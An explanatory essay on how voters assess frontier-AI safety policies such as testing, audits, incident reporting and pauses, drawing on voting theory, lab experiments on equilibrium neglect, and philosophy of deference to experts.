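# How citizens judge which AI safety policies help, and when they should defer to experts

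## What citizens are asked to judge, and what would count as judging well

An AI safety policy is a public rule meant to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most such rules concern "frontier" models, the most capable systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about them, and members of Congress are arguing over national ones. Citizens influence the outcome when they vote, answer pollsters and press their representatives. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys and found that more people favour regulating AI than oppose it. But very few people can check for themselves which rules would work. Voters have the same trouble with bank regulation and reactor design, but with AI the specialists also have little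 experience to go on, since the oldest of the three state laws took effect only in January 2026.

### The policies on the table

Seven kinds of measure take up most of the American debate in late 2026:

- Published safety frameworks: a developer sets out in public how it will assess and control catastrophic risks.
- Incident reporting: a developer tells a public agency when something has gone dangerously wrong.
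- Pre-release testing: a government agency or licensed outsider tests a model for dangerous abilities before release.
- Independent audits: outsiders check whether a company does what its safety framework promises.
- Liability: a developer pays for harm that its carelessness causes.
- Limits or pauses on development: caps on the computing power that goes into AI research, compulsory waits before a company uses a new model, or a halt to training.
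- Federal override: a national law cancels state AI laws. Lawyers call this preemption.

Some of these policies are already law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It is the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require them.

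Unlike the other policies, federal override of state AI laws reduces no risk on its own. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) recounts that Congress had failed to impose a moratorium on these laws before California acted. The states have led ever since, and the dispute now is over what a national law would put in place of their rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants any federal bill to mainly set minimum standards that states may exceed (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, and for frontier AI would allow override only on the specific issues the federal law covers (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). So a citizen judging override is comparing the state rules it would remove with the national rules that would replace them.

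### When a policy helps

A policy helps if it reduces harm compared with what would have happened without it, after counting side effects and people's reactions. A rule that requires companies to do what they were going to do anyway therefore does not help, even if the requirement is sensible.

A safety rule can backfire because of how developers respond to it. On the forum LessWrong, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed that developers register each new version of a model with an auditor and then wait a fixed number of days before using it in-house for anything except safety tests. annawang rejected a stricter variant that would also stop developers from training the next version during the wait, because it would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and because better methods would accumulate unused and produce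 a larger jump afterwards. Some people who want slower development also worry that rules could backfire. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. In a comment published with the statement, one person warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

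Whether a policy deserves support depends on four questions: is its goal right, is the danger real, would the policy reduce that danger, and what would people have to give up for it?

The question about goals is a matter of values. How much should a society care about an unlikely disaster, compared with smaller harms happening now? Should it accept slower medical progress in return for a lower chance of catastrophe? An engineer who has trained frontier models for ten years has no more authority on these questions than anyone else.

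Whether the danger is real is mostly a question of fact. California's legislature named three dangers when it passed SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025): AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control over AI systems. A citizen's feelings about biological weapons don't affect whether a chatbot can help someone make one. Whether a policy would work is also a question of fact, but often a harder one. Pre-release testing, for example, reduces harm only if the tests catch the danger and somebody can act on a bad result. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) supports compulsory testing and thinks governments should have the power to block a model, but he expects contested judgement calls whenever they use that power because the science of risk assessment is still so weak. A policy's drawbacks are partly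 a question of fact, such as how much it would delay useful products or how much of an advantage it would give China, and partly a question of how much of either to accept.

Amodei and Lifland both want to avoid a catastrophe and both want AI development to slow down, but they disagree about policy. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Their dispute is mostly about facts. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. A voter who shares both writers' values still has no easy way to tell which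 is right.

### A six-week delay

Even a careful reader may be unable to tell whether a simple-looking measure works. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to gain time to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

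Lifland's group, a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, estimated with its forecasting model that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, but even a slightly higher figure would be far below the six weeks or so that people would naturally assume.

To expect such a gap, a layperson would need to know several things that the words "six-week delay" leave out. Pretraining is only part of building a model. As Anthropic's chief scientist explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a second stage called reinforcement learning teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems, and a delay in pretraining does not by itself stop a company from doing more of that with models it already has. Research also continues during the delay, as Lifland's estimate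 assumes, so the postponed run would presumably benefit from six more weeks of ideas and experiments. In this kind of forecast, the pace also depends heavily on AI systems that help to design their successors, and a single late pretraining run barely interrupts that work.

The same announcement contained a measure that sounds much smaller. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests waits of this kind in the AI Futures Project's model. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.) Lifland also gives figures for such waits.

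| Measure | Modelled postponement | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days | dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 4 weeks | automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
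| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

The milestones differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the announced length of a delay is still a poor guide to its effect. The 42-day pretraining delay postpones progress by only two or three days, while the 14-day wait postpones it by 37. This is probably because the wait recurs with every new model and slows the loop in which AI improves AI, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. A longer wait would also do less than it seems. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not buy the extra year or two he had hoped pacing might, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

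All of these figures are a model's estimates, and the two-to-three-day figure concerns one company's voluntary action, not a law. It also measures only postponement. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its next model harder to steal and better behaved, the delay may reduce harm in a way the figure doesn't include. However, a reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. If so, there was hardly any delay, but outsiders can't easily find out.

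Neither side is neutral. Anthropic gains from a reputation for caution, and the AI Futures Project campaigns to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The estimate could still be right, but someone who cannot inspect the model has to decide how far to trust the people who built it.

### What would count as a right answer

No study has directly measured whether citizens can tell helpful AI safety policies from unhelpful ones, because there is no agreed list of policies that work. Researchers instead use four substitute standards of correctness. A study's standard of correctness is whatever it treats as the right answer when it reports that people judged well or badly.

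The best way to judge a safety law would be to pass it and see whether harm falls. This can work for common harms, but almost never for rare catastrophes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a good law would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% if the law is useless and about 95% if it works, so a decade without one favours the law by odds of only 1.05 to 1. It would take nearly 600 years without a catastrophe for the odds to reach 20 to 1. There is also no good comparison group, because the same few companies sell the same models almost everywhere and an engineered virus would cross borders. Counting lesser incidents helps a little, but a law that makes companies report incidents will raise the count even if it makes the world safer.

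Researchers usually use expert agreement as a substitute. If most specialists give the same answer, researchers can score citizens by how close they come to it. This is reasonable for vaccine safety but much less so for AI policy, where experts disagree widely. It is also a poor way to test whether deferring to experts is wise, because people who copy the experts get full marks even when the experts are wrong.

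Informed opinion is an estimate of what people would think if they knew more. Some researchers estimate it statistically by comparing people who are alike in age, income and party but differ in knowledge. Others bring citizens together, give them briefings and time, and record what they think at the end. Because participants keep their own values, this standard suits the question about goals better than expert agreement does. Its weakness is that people can learn a lot and still be mistaken, particularly if the briefings contain errors.

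In laboratory tasks, the experimenter builds the problem and therefore knows the answer. For instance, participants might vote between two rules in a small artificial economy, where one rule leaves everyone better off. The experimenter can score their judgments exactly, but judging a rule in an hour-long game is very different from judging a bill on frontier AI.

Public support for a policy does not show that citizens have judged it well. *AI Policies Under the Microscope*, from AIPI, a polling group that favours strict rules, assessed early American proposals against seven attributes and cited public support for each. For example, respondents favoured explicit restrictions on how powerful models can become by 67% to 14%. Such a poll is good evidence of what people want, but if it were used to grade their judgement, every popular policy would count as a correct answer.

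### Three routes to a judgement

A layperson is anyone without specialist knowledge of the question at hand, so a machine-learning engineer is a layperson about liability law. Laypeople can judge a policy directly by weighing the arguments and evidence on whether it would work. The main hazard, as the six-week delay shows, is that they can lack relevant knowledge without realizing it. Someone who takes the six weeks at face value doesn't notice that they have skipped a step.

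Instead of studying the details of a policy, people can also rely on a cue, a simple signal such as an endorsement from a party or campaign group. A cue is useful when the endorser wants what the voter wants and has looked into the policy.

Deferring, unlike following a cue, means adopting an expert's answer because you believe the expert knows more. A person who first guessed six weeks and drops to one week on hearing the AI Futures Project's figure has deferred in part. People who defer judge whom to believe instead of whether the policy works, and they can get that wrong too. One voter may treat a statement as a cue while another defers to it. For example, one reader of *Pacing the Frontier* may back a slowdown because employees are asking for limits on their own industry, which seems telling whatever their reasons. Another may accept that AI could soon advance beyond human control because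 the signatories build the systems and should know.

Deference makes sense only for facts, but experts rarely separate facts from values when they give advice. Amodei's phrase "infeasible and undesirable" combines a factual claim with a value judgment. A voter could accept his view of what is feasible and still decide independently how many more years they would wait for new medicines in exchange for a safer path.

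## Models of citizens who judge a policy for themselves

To judge an AI safety policy directly, a citizen has to learn about it. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) that for most voters this isn't worth the time. A sensible person keeps collecting information only while the next piece is worth more than the effort of getting it. Political information can help a voter choose the better party, but they gain from that choice only if their own vote decides the election, which is very unlikely. Someone with a great deal at stake therefore has almost as little reason to study as someone with nothing at stake. Downs called the resulting ignorance "a highly rational response to the facts of political life", and it is usually known as rational ignorance.

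A single vote is as unlikely to decide an election as Downs supposed. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used polls taken shortly before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. In the four states where a vote was most likely to matter, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

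Downs made exceptions for people who enjoy following politics, expect a very close race, or want to sway other voters or lobby the government. Everyone also picks up a little from the news and from friends without trying. But most people who could explain what a safety framework is are probably among the exceptions, so they are a poor guide to what other voters know.

A more serious objection is that Downs counts only the voter's personal gain. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), considers the benefit to everyone. Ord proves that in a single-stage election that isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one in the number of voters. The proof requires only that the forecast of vote shares has a single peak. A deciding vote is less likely in a larger electorate,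 but it is also worth more because a better government benefits more citizens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better candidate is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million Americans, and that a voter has the average 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. A correct vote is then worth less than a hundredth of a cent to the voter but $5,000 to the country. If a weekend of reading raises the voter's chance of choosing correctly from 55% to 60%, the reading is worth about $250 to the country. So a public-spirited voter can have good reason to study, particularly on a subject like AI catastrophe, which would harm everyone. But a candidate's view on AI testing is one position among dozens, and many voters will rely on a party label or an endorsement instead, which takes far less time.

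### When a crowd does better than its members

Poorly informed voters may still choose well together. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose people vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and the votes are statistically independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. For an odd number of voters *n*, that chance is:

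P(majority right) = Σ [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which those voters are a majority. The votes behave like tosses of a coin slightly weighted towards the right answer. A majority of tosses can easily be wrong when there are only a few, but this is much less likely when there are thousands.

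If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 voters it is right 99.9% of the time. Rational ignorance would then largely stop being a problem for democracy, because voters would only need to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never is.

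The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. It therefore applies better to whether a testing rule would reduce harm than to how much delay to medicine is acceptable.

Independence is the least plausible of the assumptions. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee it, even though nobody can copy anyone else's vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never meet can still make the same mistake for the same reason. They may have read the same misleading report or all think about the problem in the same unhelpful terms.

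Suppose the public evidence on a policy is sound 80% of the time and misleading 20%. Each voter is right 60% of the time when the evidence is sound and 35% when it is misleading. Overall, a voter is still right 55% of the time (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 35%).

| Number of voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 78% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 80% |
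| 1,000,001 | almost 100% | 80% |

When voters all rely on the same evidence, adding more of them soon stops helping, because "group performance in the limit is as good as the facts" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The majority of a million voters will nearly always be right when the evidence is sound and wrong when it is misleading, so the majority is right about as often as the evidence is sound.

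It is much more believable that voters err independently *given* the evidence they share. But under that assumption, the theorem yields near-certainty only if each voter is right more often than not whatever the evidence looks like, even when it is misleading, and there is little reason to expect that.

Citizens are especially likely to share errors on a new and technical subject, though experts can share errors too. Most adults have dealt with a bank or a hospital, and their experiences differ, so some of their mistakes differ too. Almost nobody has personal experience of a frontier model's safety test, so people rely on the same few companies, news stories and films, and often on the same misleading words. For example, everyone who takes a "six-week delay" in pretraining at face value overestimates its effect, and nobody makes the opposite mistake to balance them. Downs adds that people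 who want to persuade voters will pass on only the facts that favour their side, so even accurate information can push many voters the same way.

### Forgetting that people will react

Economists have measured one error that voters share. In *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2016) divide a policy's effects into direct effects, which would occur even if everyone kept behaving as before, and indirect effects, which occur because people respond to the policy. They propose that voters see the direct effects clearly but underestimate the indirect ones. If so, voters will like a wider road because it gives today's traffic more room, and underestimate how many more cars it will attract. They will dislike a carbon tax because it raises prices, and underestimate how much it will cut emissions.

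To test this, the researchers used two simple games to create a policy whose merits were beyond dispute. In each game, two players choose to cooperate or defect, and earn points worth a third of a dollar apiece. The original game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The policy changes this game by taking one point from anyone who cooperates and four from anyone who defects.

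| What happens | Your points, original game | Your points, taxed game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 3 | 2 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 11 | 7 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

The tax lowers every number in the table, but it makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. Self-interested players will both defect in the original game and earn 5 each, while in the taxed game they will both cooperate and earn 8 each.

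The gain of three points starts with a loss, because the tax takes four points from you if both players keep defecting (from 5 to 1). You regain one point by switching to cooperation (from 1 to 2) and gain another six when the other player switches too (from 2 to 8), so nearly all of the benefit comes from the other player's switch. If you play your best move in each game, your expected gain from the tax is −3 + 6*d*, where *d* is how much you expect the tax to raise the other player's probability of cooperating. You should vote for the tax only if you expect that probability to rise by more than 50 percentage points.

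The researchers recruited 768 students at Berkeley and Brown. Most played five rounds of the original game, each against a different partner, and then chose whether to play the original or the taxed game for the next five. In control sessions, where a computer made the choice, 92% cooperated with the tax and 16% without it. Although the taxed game was clearly better, 53.6% of the 528 students who voted chose the original.

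Rational ignorance doesn't explain this result. In some sessions, the choice of one randomly picked member of a group of six decided the game, so each student had a 1 in 6 chance of deciding, with real money at stake and no time limit. Still, 53% chose the worse game. Attachment to the familiar and dislike of taxes don't seem to explain the result either. Other students started in the better game, and half of them voted to switch to the worse one, which the instructions presented as adding a subsidy.

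The students underestimated how much the tax would change other people's behavior. Those who began with the original game expected it to raise cooperation by 35 percentage points on average, but the actual increase was 76 points. The more a student underestimated the change, the more likely they were to vote for the worse game.

That correlation could have arisen if students voted first and made up a justification afterwards, so the researchers ran an experiment with 192 students to test this. They fixed each student's moves and paired the student with a computer that cooperated as often as earlier players had. They showed half the students real results from earlier groups in which 50% of players had cooperated in both games. The other half saw real results from groups in which 17% had cooperated without the tax and 83% with it. Of the students who saw equal cooperation in both games, 76%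 voted for the worse game, compared with just under 42% of those who saw the tax raise cooperation. So beliefs about how other people will react cause the mistaken votes, and showing voters a single relevant fact can correct many of them.

Dal Bó and colleagues studied students at elite universities playing games with only two moves, and they suspect that ordinary voters facing real policies do worse. Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini (2025), in *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy*, ran similar games with a representative sample of the UK population and again found the beneficial reform unpopular. Its supporters were mainly people who scored well on reasoning tests and believed the other players had too. The researchers varied what participants learned about the others' scores, which let them show that this belief affected the vote.

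Even a citizen who fully understands a rule may therefore oppose it because they doubt that others will understand it and adapt. They may be right to oppose it, since a rule that works only if people change their behaviour does little good if they don't. Similarly, Nunnari and colleagues found that support for a real policy, a carbon tax, depended on how people expected others to respond to it.

Congestion charges are another real case. *Equilibrium Neglect and Political Feasibility* reports that people surveyed in six American metropolitan areas underestimated how much a charge would reduce traffic, and that those who expected a smaller reduction opposed the charge more strongly. This is only a correlation, and some opponents may have expected less because they already disliked the charge.

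### A reform that pessimists can support

If voters misjudge how others will react, a government can try to correct them or design the policy so that the mistake matters less. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, tried the second approach in a laboratory in Valencia. Their participants started with the same prisoner's dilemma and then voted on one of three reforms, each making cooperation the best move. The first was the tax from the earlier experiment. The second kept the tax and added a prize, paid by the defector, for anyone who cooperated while their partner defected. The third dropped the tax and used a larger prize and penalty.

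| Reform | You cooperate, the other defects | Both cooperate | Share voting for the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax only | 2 | 8 | 27.5% |
| Tax and prize | 7 | 8 | 41.7% |
| Larger prize, no tax | 11 | 9 | 70% |

A voter who plans to cooperate but thinks everyone else will keep defecting can expect 5 points without a reform. They vote against the tax because it would leave them with 2, and for the prize because it would give them 7 or 11. Once the prize is in place, nearly everyone cooperates and hardly anyone collects it. Ghidoni and colleagues compare the prize to the rule in some countries that moves registered organ donors up the waiting list. People who doubt that others will register have more reason to register themselves, and if everyone registers, nobody moves up the list but there are more organs for all.

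The plain tax won much less support in Valencia than in the American experiment, where about 47% voted for it under the same voting rule. Ghidoni and colleagues think this may be partly because they recruited mostly from a large public university, whereas the American experiment recruited from two highly selective ones, though the instructions and screens also differed slightly. They also found that most people who voted against a reform made a second mistake, overestimating how much cooperation there would be without it, even after five rounds of watching others defect. This helps explain why the smaller prize persuaded fewer people. If you expect your partner to cooperate anyway, the original game looks good and the tax looks like a pure loss. The last design removed the tax and enlarged the prize at the same time, so the jump to 70% doesn't show which change mattered more.

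The better design did not make participants better judges. About three-quarters of those offered the larger prize still underestimated how much others would cooperate under the reform. They voted for the better policy because it looked good even to people with mistaken beliefs. Presumably someone could make a harmful policy attractive in the same way.

### An illustration: testing the largest training runs

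The same reasoning applies to AI rules. Suppose a law requires outside testing of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In this example, which uses invented numbers, ten training runs a year are above the limit, each carries one unit of risk, and testing halves a run's risk. If developers carry on as before, the total risk falls from ten units to five. A voter who considers only this direct effect will like the law.

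But developers can respond by moving training to another country, keeping each run just under the limit, or, if the law counts only pretraining, shifting more of the work to later stages of training. If four of the ten runs escape the law, the total is seven units, with three from the six tested runs and four from the others. The law still helps, but much less than it seemed to. If the runs that escape also become twice as dangerous, perhaps because they have moved somewhere with weaker security, the total is eleven and the law has done harm. On that assumption, the law does harm whenever more than a third of the runs escape.

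Companies' reactions to a rule can also make it better than it looks. Suppose every company would like to test more thoroughly but fears that its rivals would use the time to get ahead. The companies are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and a testing rule that binds them all works like the tax in the experiment. It imposes a cost on each company but removes the competitive reason to skimp on testing. Voters who notice only the cost and delay will undervalue the rule. The model therefore implies that citizens will overrate rules that are easy to evade and underrate rules that would reduce the pressure to race, not that they will be too fond of AI regulation in general or too hostile to it.

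Outside the laboratory, somebody will usually point out how people would react to a policy. Companies that dislike a rule have an incentive to warn that it will drive work abroad, whether or not that is true. Dal Bó and colleagues note that politicians and the media may correct voters' mistakes or exploit them. A voter who has heard the warning still has to guess whether four runs would move abroad or none, and the answer depends on facts few people know, such as the cost of moving a data centre.

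### Voting on past results

Voters can avoid much of this guesswork by waiting to see how things turn out. In Downs's model, they judge a government chiefly by its performance in the period just ending, because this lets them rely on facts instead of promises. Political scientists call this retrospective voting.

Experience helps when results come quickly. In one version of their experiment, Dal Bó and colleagues had 120 students vote again before each of the last five rounds. The share choosing the worse game fell from 50.8% in the first vote to 28.3% in the fifth. But about three-quarters of those who still chose the worse game in the last vote had already tried the better one, and most of these had seen enough cooperation there to know that it paid more.

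Rare disasters give voters almost no experience of this kind. Suppose again that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and that a good law would halve it. A government that passes no law has a 96% chance of completing a four-year term without a catastrophe, and one that passes the law has a 98% chance. Voters will nearly always see no catastrophe in either case. They will notice the law's drawbacks, such as late products and higher prices, so voters who judge by results would tend to punish the government that made them safer. If a catastrophe did happen, they might well vote out a government whose law had halved the risk.

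In Downs's model, voters compare what they got from the government with what the opposition would have given them. When a disaster doesn't happen, nobody can tell whether it would have happened under the opposition.

### Whether mistakes cancel out

Defenders of the electorate reply that individual voters may know very little, but they err in different directions, so their mistakes cancel out and the informed minority decides the result. Suppose 10% of voters know which policy is better and the other 90% vote as if by tossing a coin. On average, half of that 90% will choose correctly, so 55% of all votes will be correct, and in a large electorate the better policy is almost certain to win.

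This works if voters' errors are independent and voters are right more than half the time on average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they needn't all be equally good judges. Many can be right less than half the time if others are right often enough to keep the average above half. But the second condition can easily fail. If the uninformed 90% lean only slightly towards the worse policy, by 56% to 44%, the average falls just below half. A large enough electorate will then almost always choose the worse policy, even if the informed minority all vote for the better one.

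The students in the American experiment leaned toward the worse game by about this much. If 1,001 voters each had the same 53.6% chance of choosing the worse game, and chose independently, it would win about 99% of the time. If they voted like the participants in Valencia who were offered the larger prize, the better game would win practically every time, although most of those participants also misjudged how others would behave.

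## When a layperson can justifiably trust an expert

Voters who can't foresee how companies will react to a testing rule could ask someone who can, but they would need to know whom to ask. In papers published in 1985 and 1991, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is at least partly blind, because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons, couldn't assess them, and doesn't know what other experts have said against them. He still thought that people could gain knowledge by trusting experts and that deferring is sometimes rational, even though they can't check whether they have chosen their expert well.

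Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that someone who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim can still have reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. Most patients can't follow the chemistry of a drug, but they can find out whether the doctor has a licence and whether earlier patients recovered. Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows far more truths about a subject than most people do and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. A person with a reputation for expertise may lack that knowledge or the ability to use it.

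Goldman focuses on the hard case where two apparent experts contradict each other. Laypeople can't choose between them by applying some philosophers' view that people may believe whatever they are told unless they have a reason not to, since nobody can believe both sides. Goldman names five kinds of evidence that might favour one expert: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

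### The experts' arguments

An expert's argument usually mixes exoteric statements, which a layperson can check, with esoteric statements, which belong to the expert's subject and which a layperson can't judge true or false. "Anthropic put off pretraining until January" is exoteric, because anyone can read the announcement. "The delay will postpone dangerous AI by two or three days" is esoteric. Even when laypeople accept an expert's evidence, they struggle to tell how strongly it supports the conclusion.

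An argument can justify a listener's belief directly or indirectly. The justification is direct if the listener has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. That seldom happens when most of the premises can be checked only by experts. The justification is indirect if the listener watches how the experts argue and infers which of them knows more. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, a listener who can't tell whether the answers are correct may still reasonably suspect that the first expert knows the subject better. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign, and puts even less weight on quick, smooth replies, because debaters and coached witnesses practise them.

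A layperson can sometimes judge a dispute by checking whether each side answers the other's evidence. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) imagines someone who denies evolution and says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are no such fossils. Anyone can see that this isn't an answer. But if the denier had said that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, a listener who knew no zoology couldn't have judged the reply, because it at least has the form of an answer. Laypeople can therefore use this test to spot someone who ignores the evidence, but not someone who has prepared a plausible reply. In disputes over AI rules, companies and campaign groups can both afford to prepare such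 replies.

### How much agreement adds

A layperson might instead count how many experts are on each side. Goldman's objection is that some of them may simply be following others. His example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Let H be the claim in dispute, X the fact that one expert endorses it, and Y the fact that a second expert does too. Hearing both endorsements multiplies the odds on H by:

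P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The vertical bar means "given that". The first bracket is the worth of the first endorsement, and the second is what the second endorsement adds. A disciple who always agrees with the guru is exactly as accurate as the guru. But the disciple agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who copies the guru only 40% of the time also adds nothing if they are just as likely to copy a mistake as a truth.

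Suppose seven experts are each right 70% of the time about whether a rule would reduce harm, and a citizen starts out thinking it equally likely that it would or wouldn't. Five experts say it would and two say it wouldn't. If all seven reached their views separately, each "yes" multiplies the odds that the rule would reduce harm by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. There are three more "yes" answers than "no" answers, so the odds are 2.33³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. But if the five all copied one person, the citizen has only one separate "yes" against two "no" answers, and the odds fall to 0.43 to 1, a probability of 30%.

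Experts usually read a colleague's work and look for mistakes, which is something between working alone and copying. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who takes an answer from a classmate but has a 50% chance of catching any error in it. If four experts separately check a fifth's reasoning with the same chance of catching an error, and never reject a correct answer, the agreement of all five is nearly as strong evidence as if each had worked alone.

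| How the five reached their view | Chance that they are right, with two independent experts against them |
|---|---|
| Each worked separately | 93% |
| One worked it out and four checked it | 87% |
| One worked it out and four copied | 30% |

Many people's opinions can provide no more evidence than one person's, even if nobody copies. In another of Barnett's examples, one person judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, while millions of others judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the one person says "female", an onlooker should be undecided, because everyone using the strut method was certain to agree. Similarly, if ten analysts put the same figures into the same forecasting model of AI progress, their ten forecasts provide no more evidence than one.

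A citizen should also question the assumption that each expert is right 70% of the time. A thousand independent experts with that record would split roughly 700 to 300. If they split almost evenly, say 501 to 499, they are probably less reliable than the citizen assumed, or not independent. The calculation doesn't account for this because it uses only the size of the lead, so it would make the majority 84% likely to be right, the same as for a vote of 2 to 0.

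In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) rejects the principle that an expert's followers give others no additional reason to believe the expert. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt explain the objection with the example of a weather forecaster. People who rely on the forecaster may be hopeless at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters. If several sensible people who know the forecaster's record accept the forecast, a newcomer has more reason to accept it too.

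Barnett's reply to a related argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey helps settle the disagreement between Goldman and Coady. Learning that a follower approves of a leader gives you evidence about the leader if you didn't already know the follower would approve. Once you know that they approve, hearing them repeat the leader's conclusion gives you no further evidence. So Goldman is right about followers whose agreement was certain in advance, and Coady is right about those who might have chosen a different leader.

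But a good choice of leader only partly makes up for the lack of separate judgements. Suppose you infer from the four copyists' choice that their leader is right 85% of the time instead of 70%. The chance that the five are right then rises from 30% to 51%. The leader would have to be right almost 99% of the time to bring it back to 93%. Coady's point is therefore most useful where followers know the leader's work well and the leader is very good. In *What to Believe Now*, a review of a later book by Coady, Alexandra (2014) finds the point persuasive for climate science. Alexandra argues that climate scientists know who in their field is competent, so their majority view carries weight even if most of them rely on a few colleagues.

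Experts can also give independent judgements on request. A doctor who gives a second opinion may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* uses this example to show that experts can speak independently while still considering their colleagues' views when forming their private beliefs. It argues that agreement between such experts is a better guide to the truth. A government could have reviewers of an AI rule write down their assessments before they see one another's. It should probably also choose reviewers with different training, since groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a mistaken hypothesis, according to *Value of Independence between Experts*.

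### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement among experts. Established experts award a degree or licence to newcomers who have mastered the field's methods and accepted its basic findings. A credential is therefore no more reliable than the field that awards it. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

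Interests are often easier for outsiders to discover. If one of two rivals has a reason to mislead and the other has none, and a layperson knows nothing else about them, Goldman thinks it reasonable to trust the other more. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Studies that non-profit organisations had sponsored reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies that drug companies had sponsored. Some of this gap may have arisen because companies paid for studies only of drugs they expected to do well, but a reader would still be wise to discount a company's good news. (Even an honest expert who wants a particular outcome can choose which facts to pass on, and economists have modelled how far listeners should believe such advice.)

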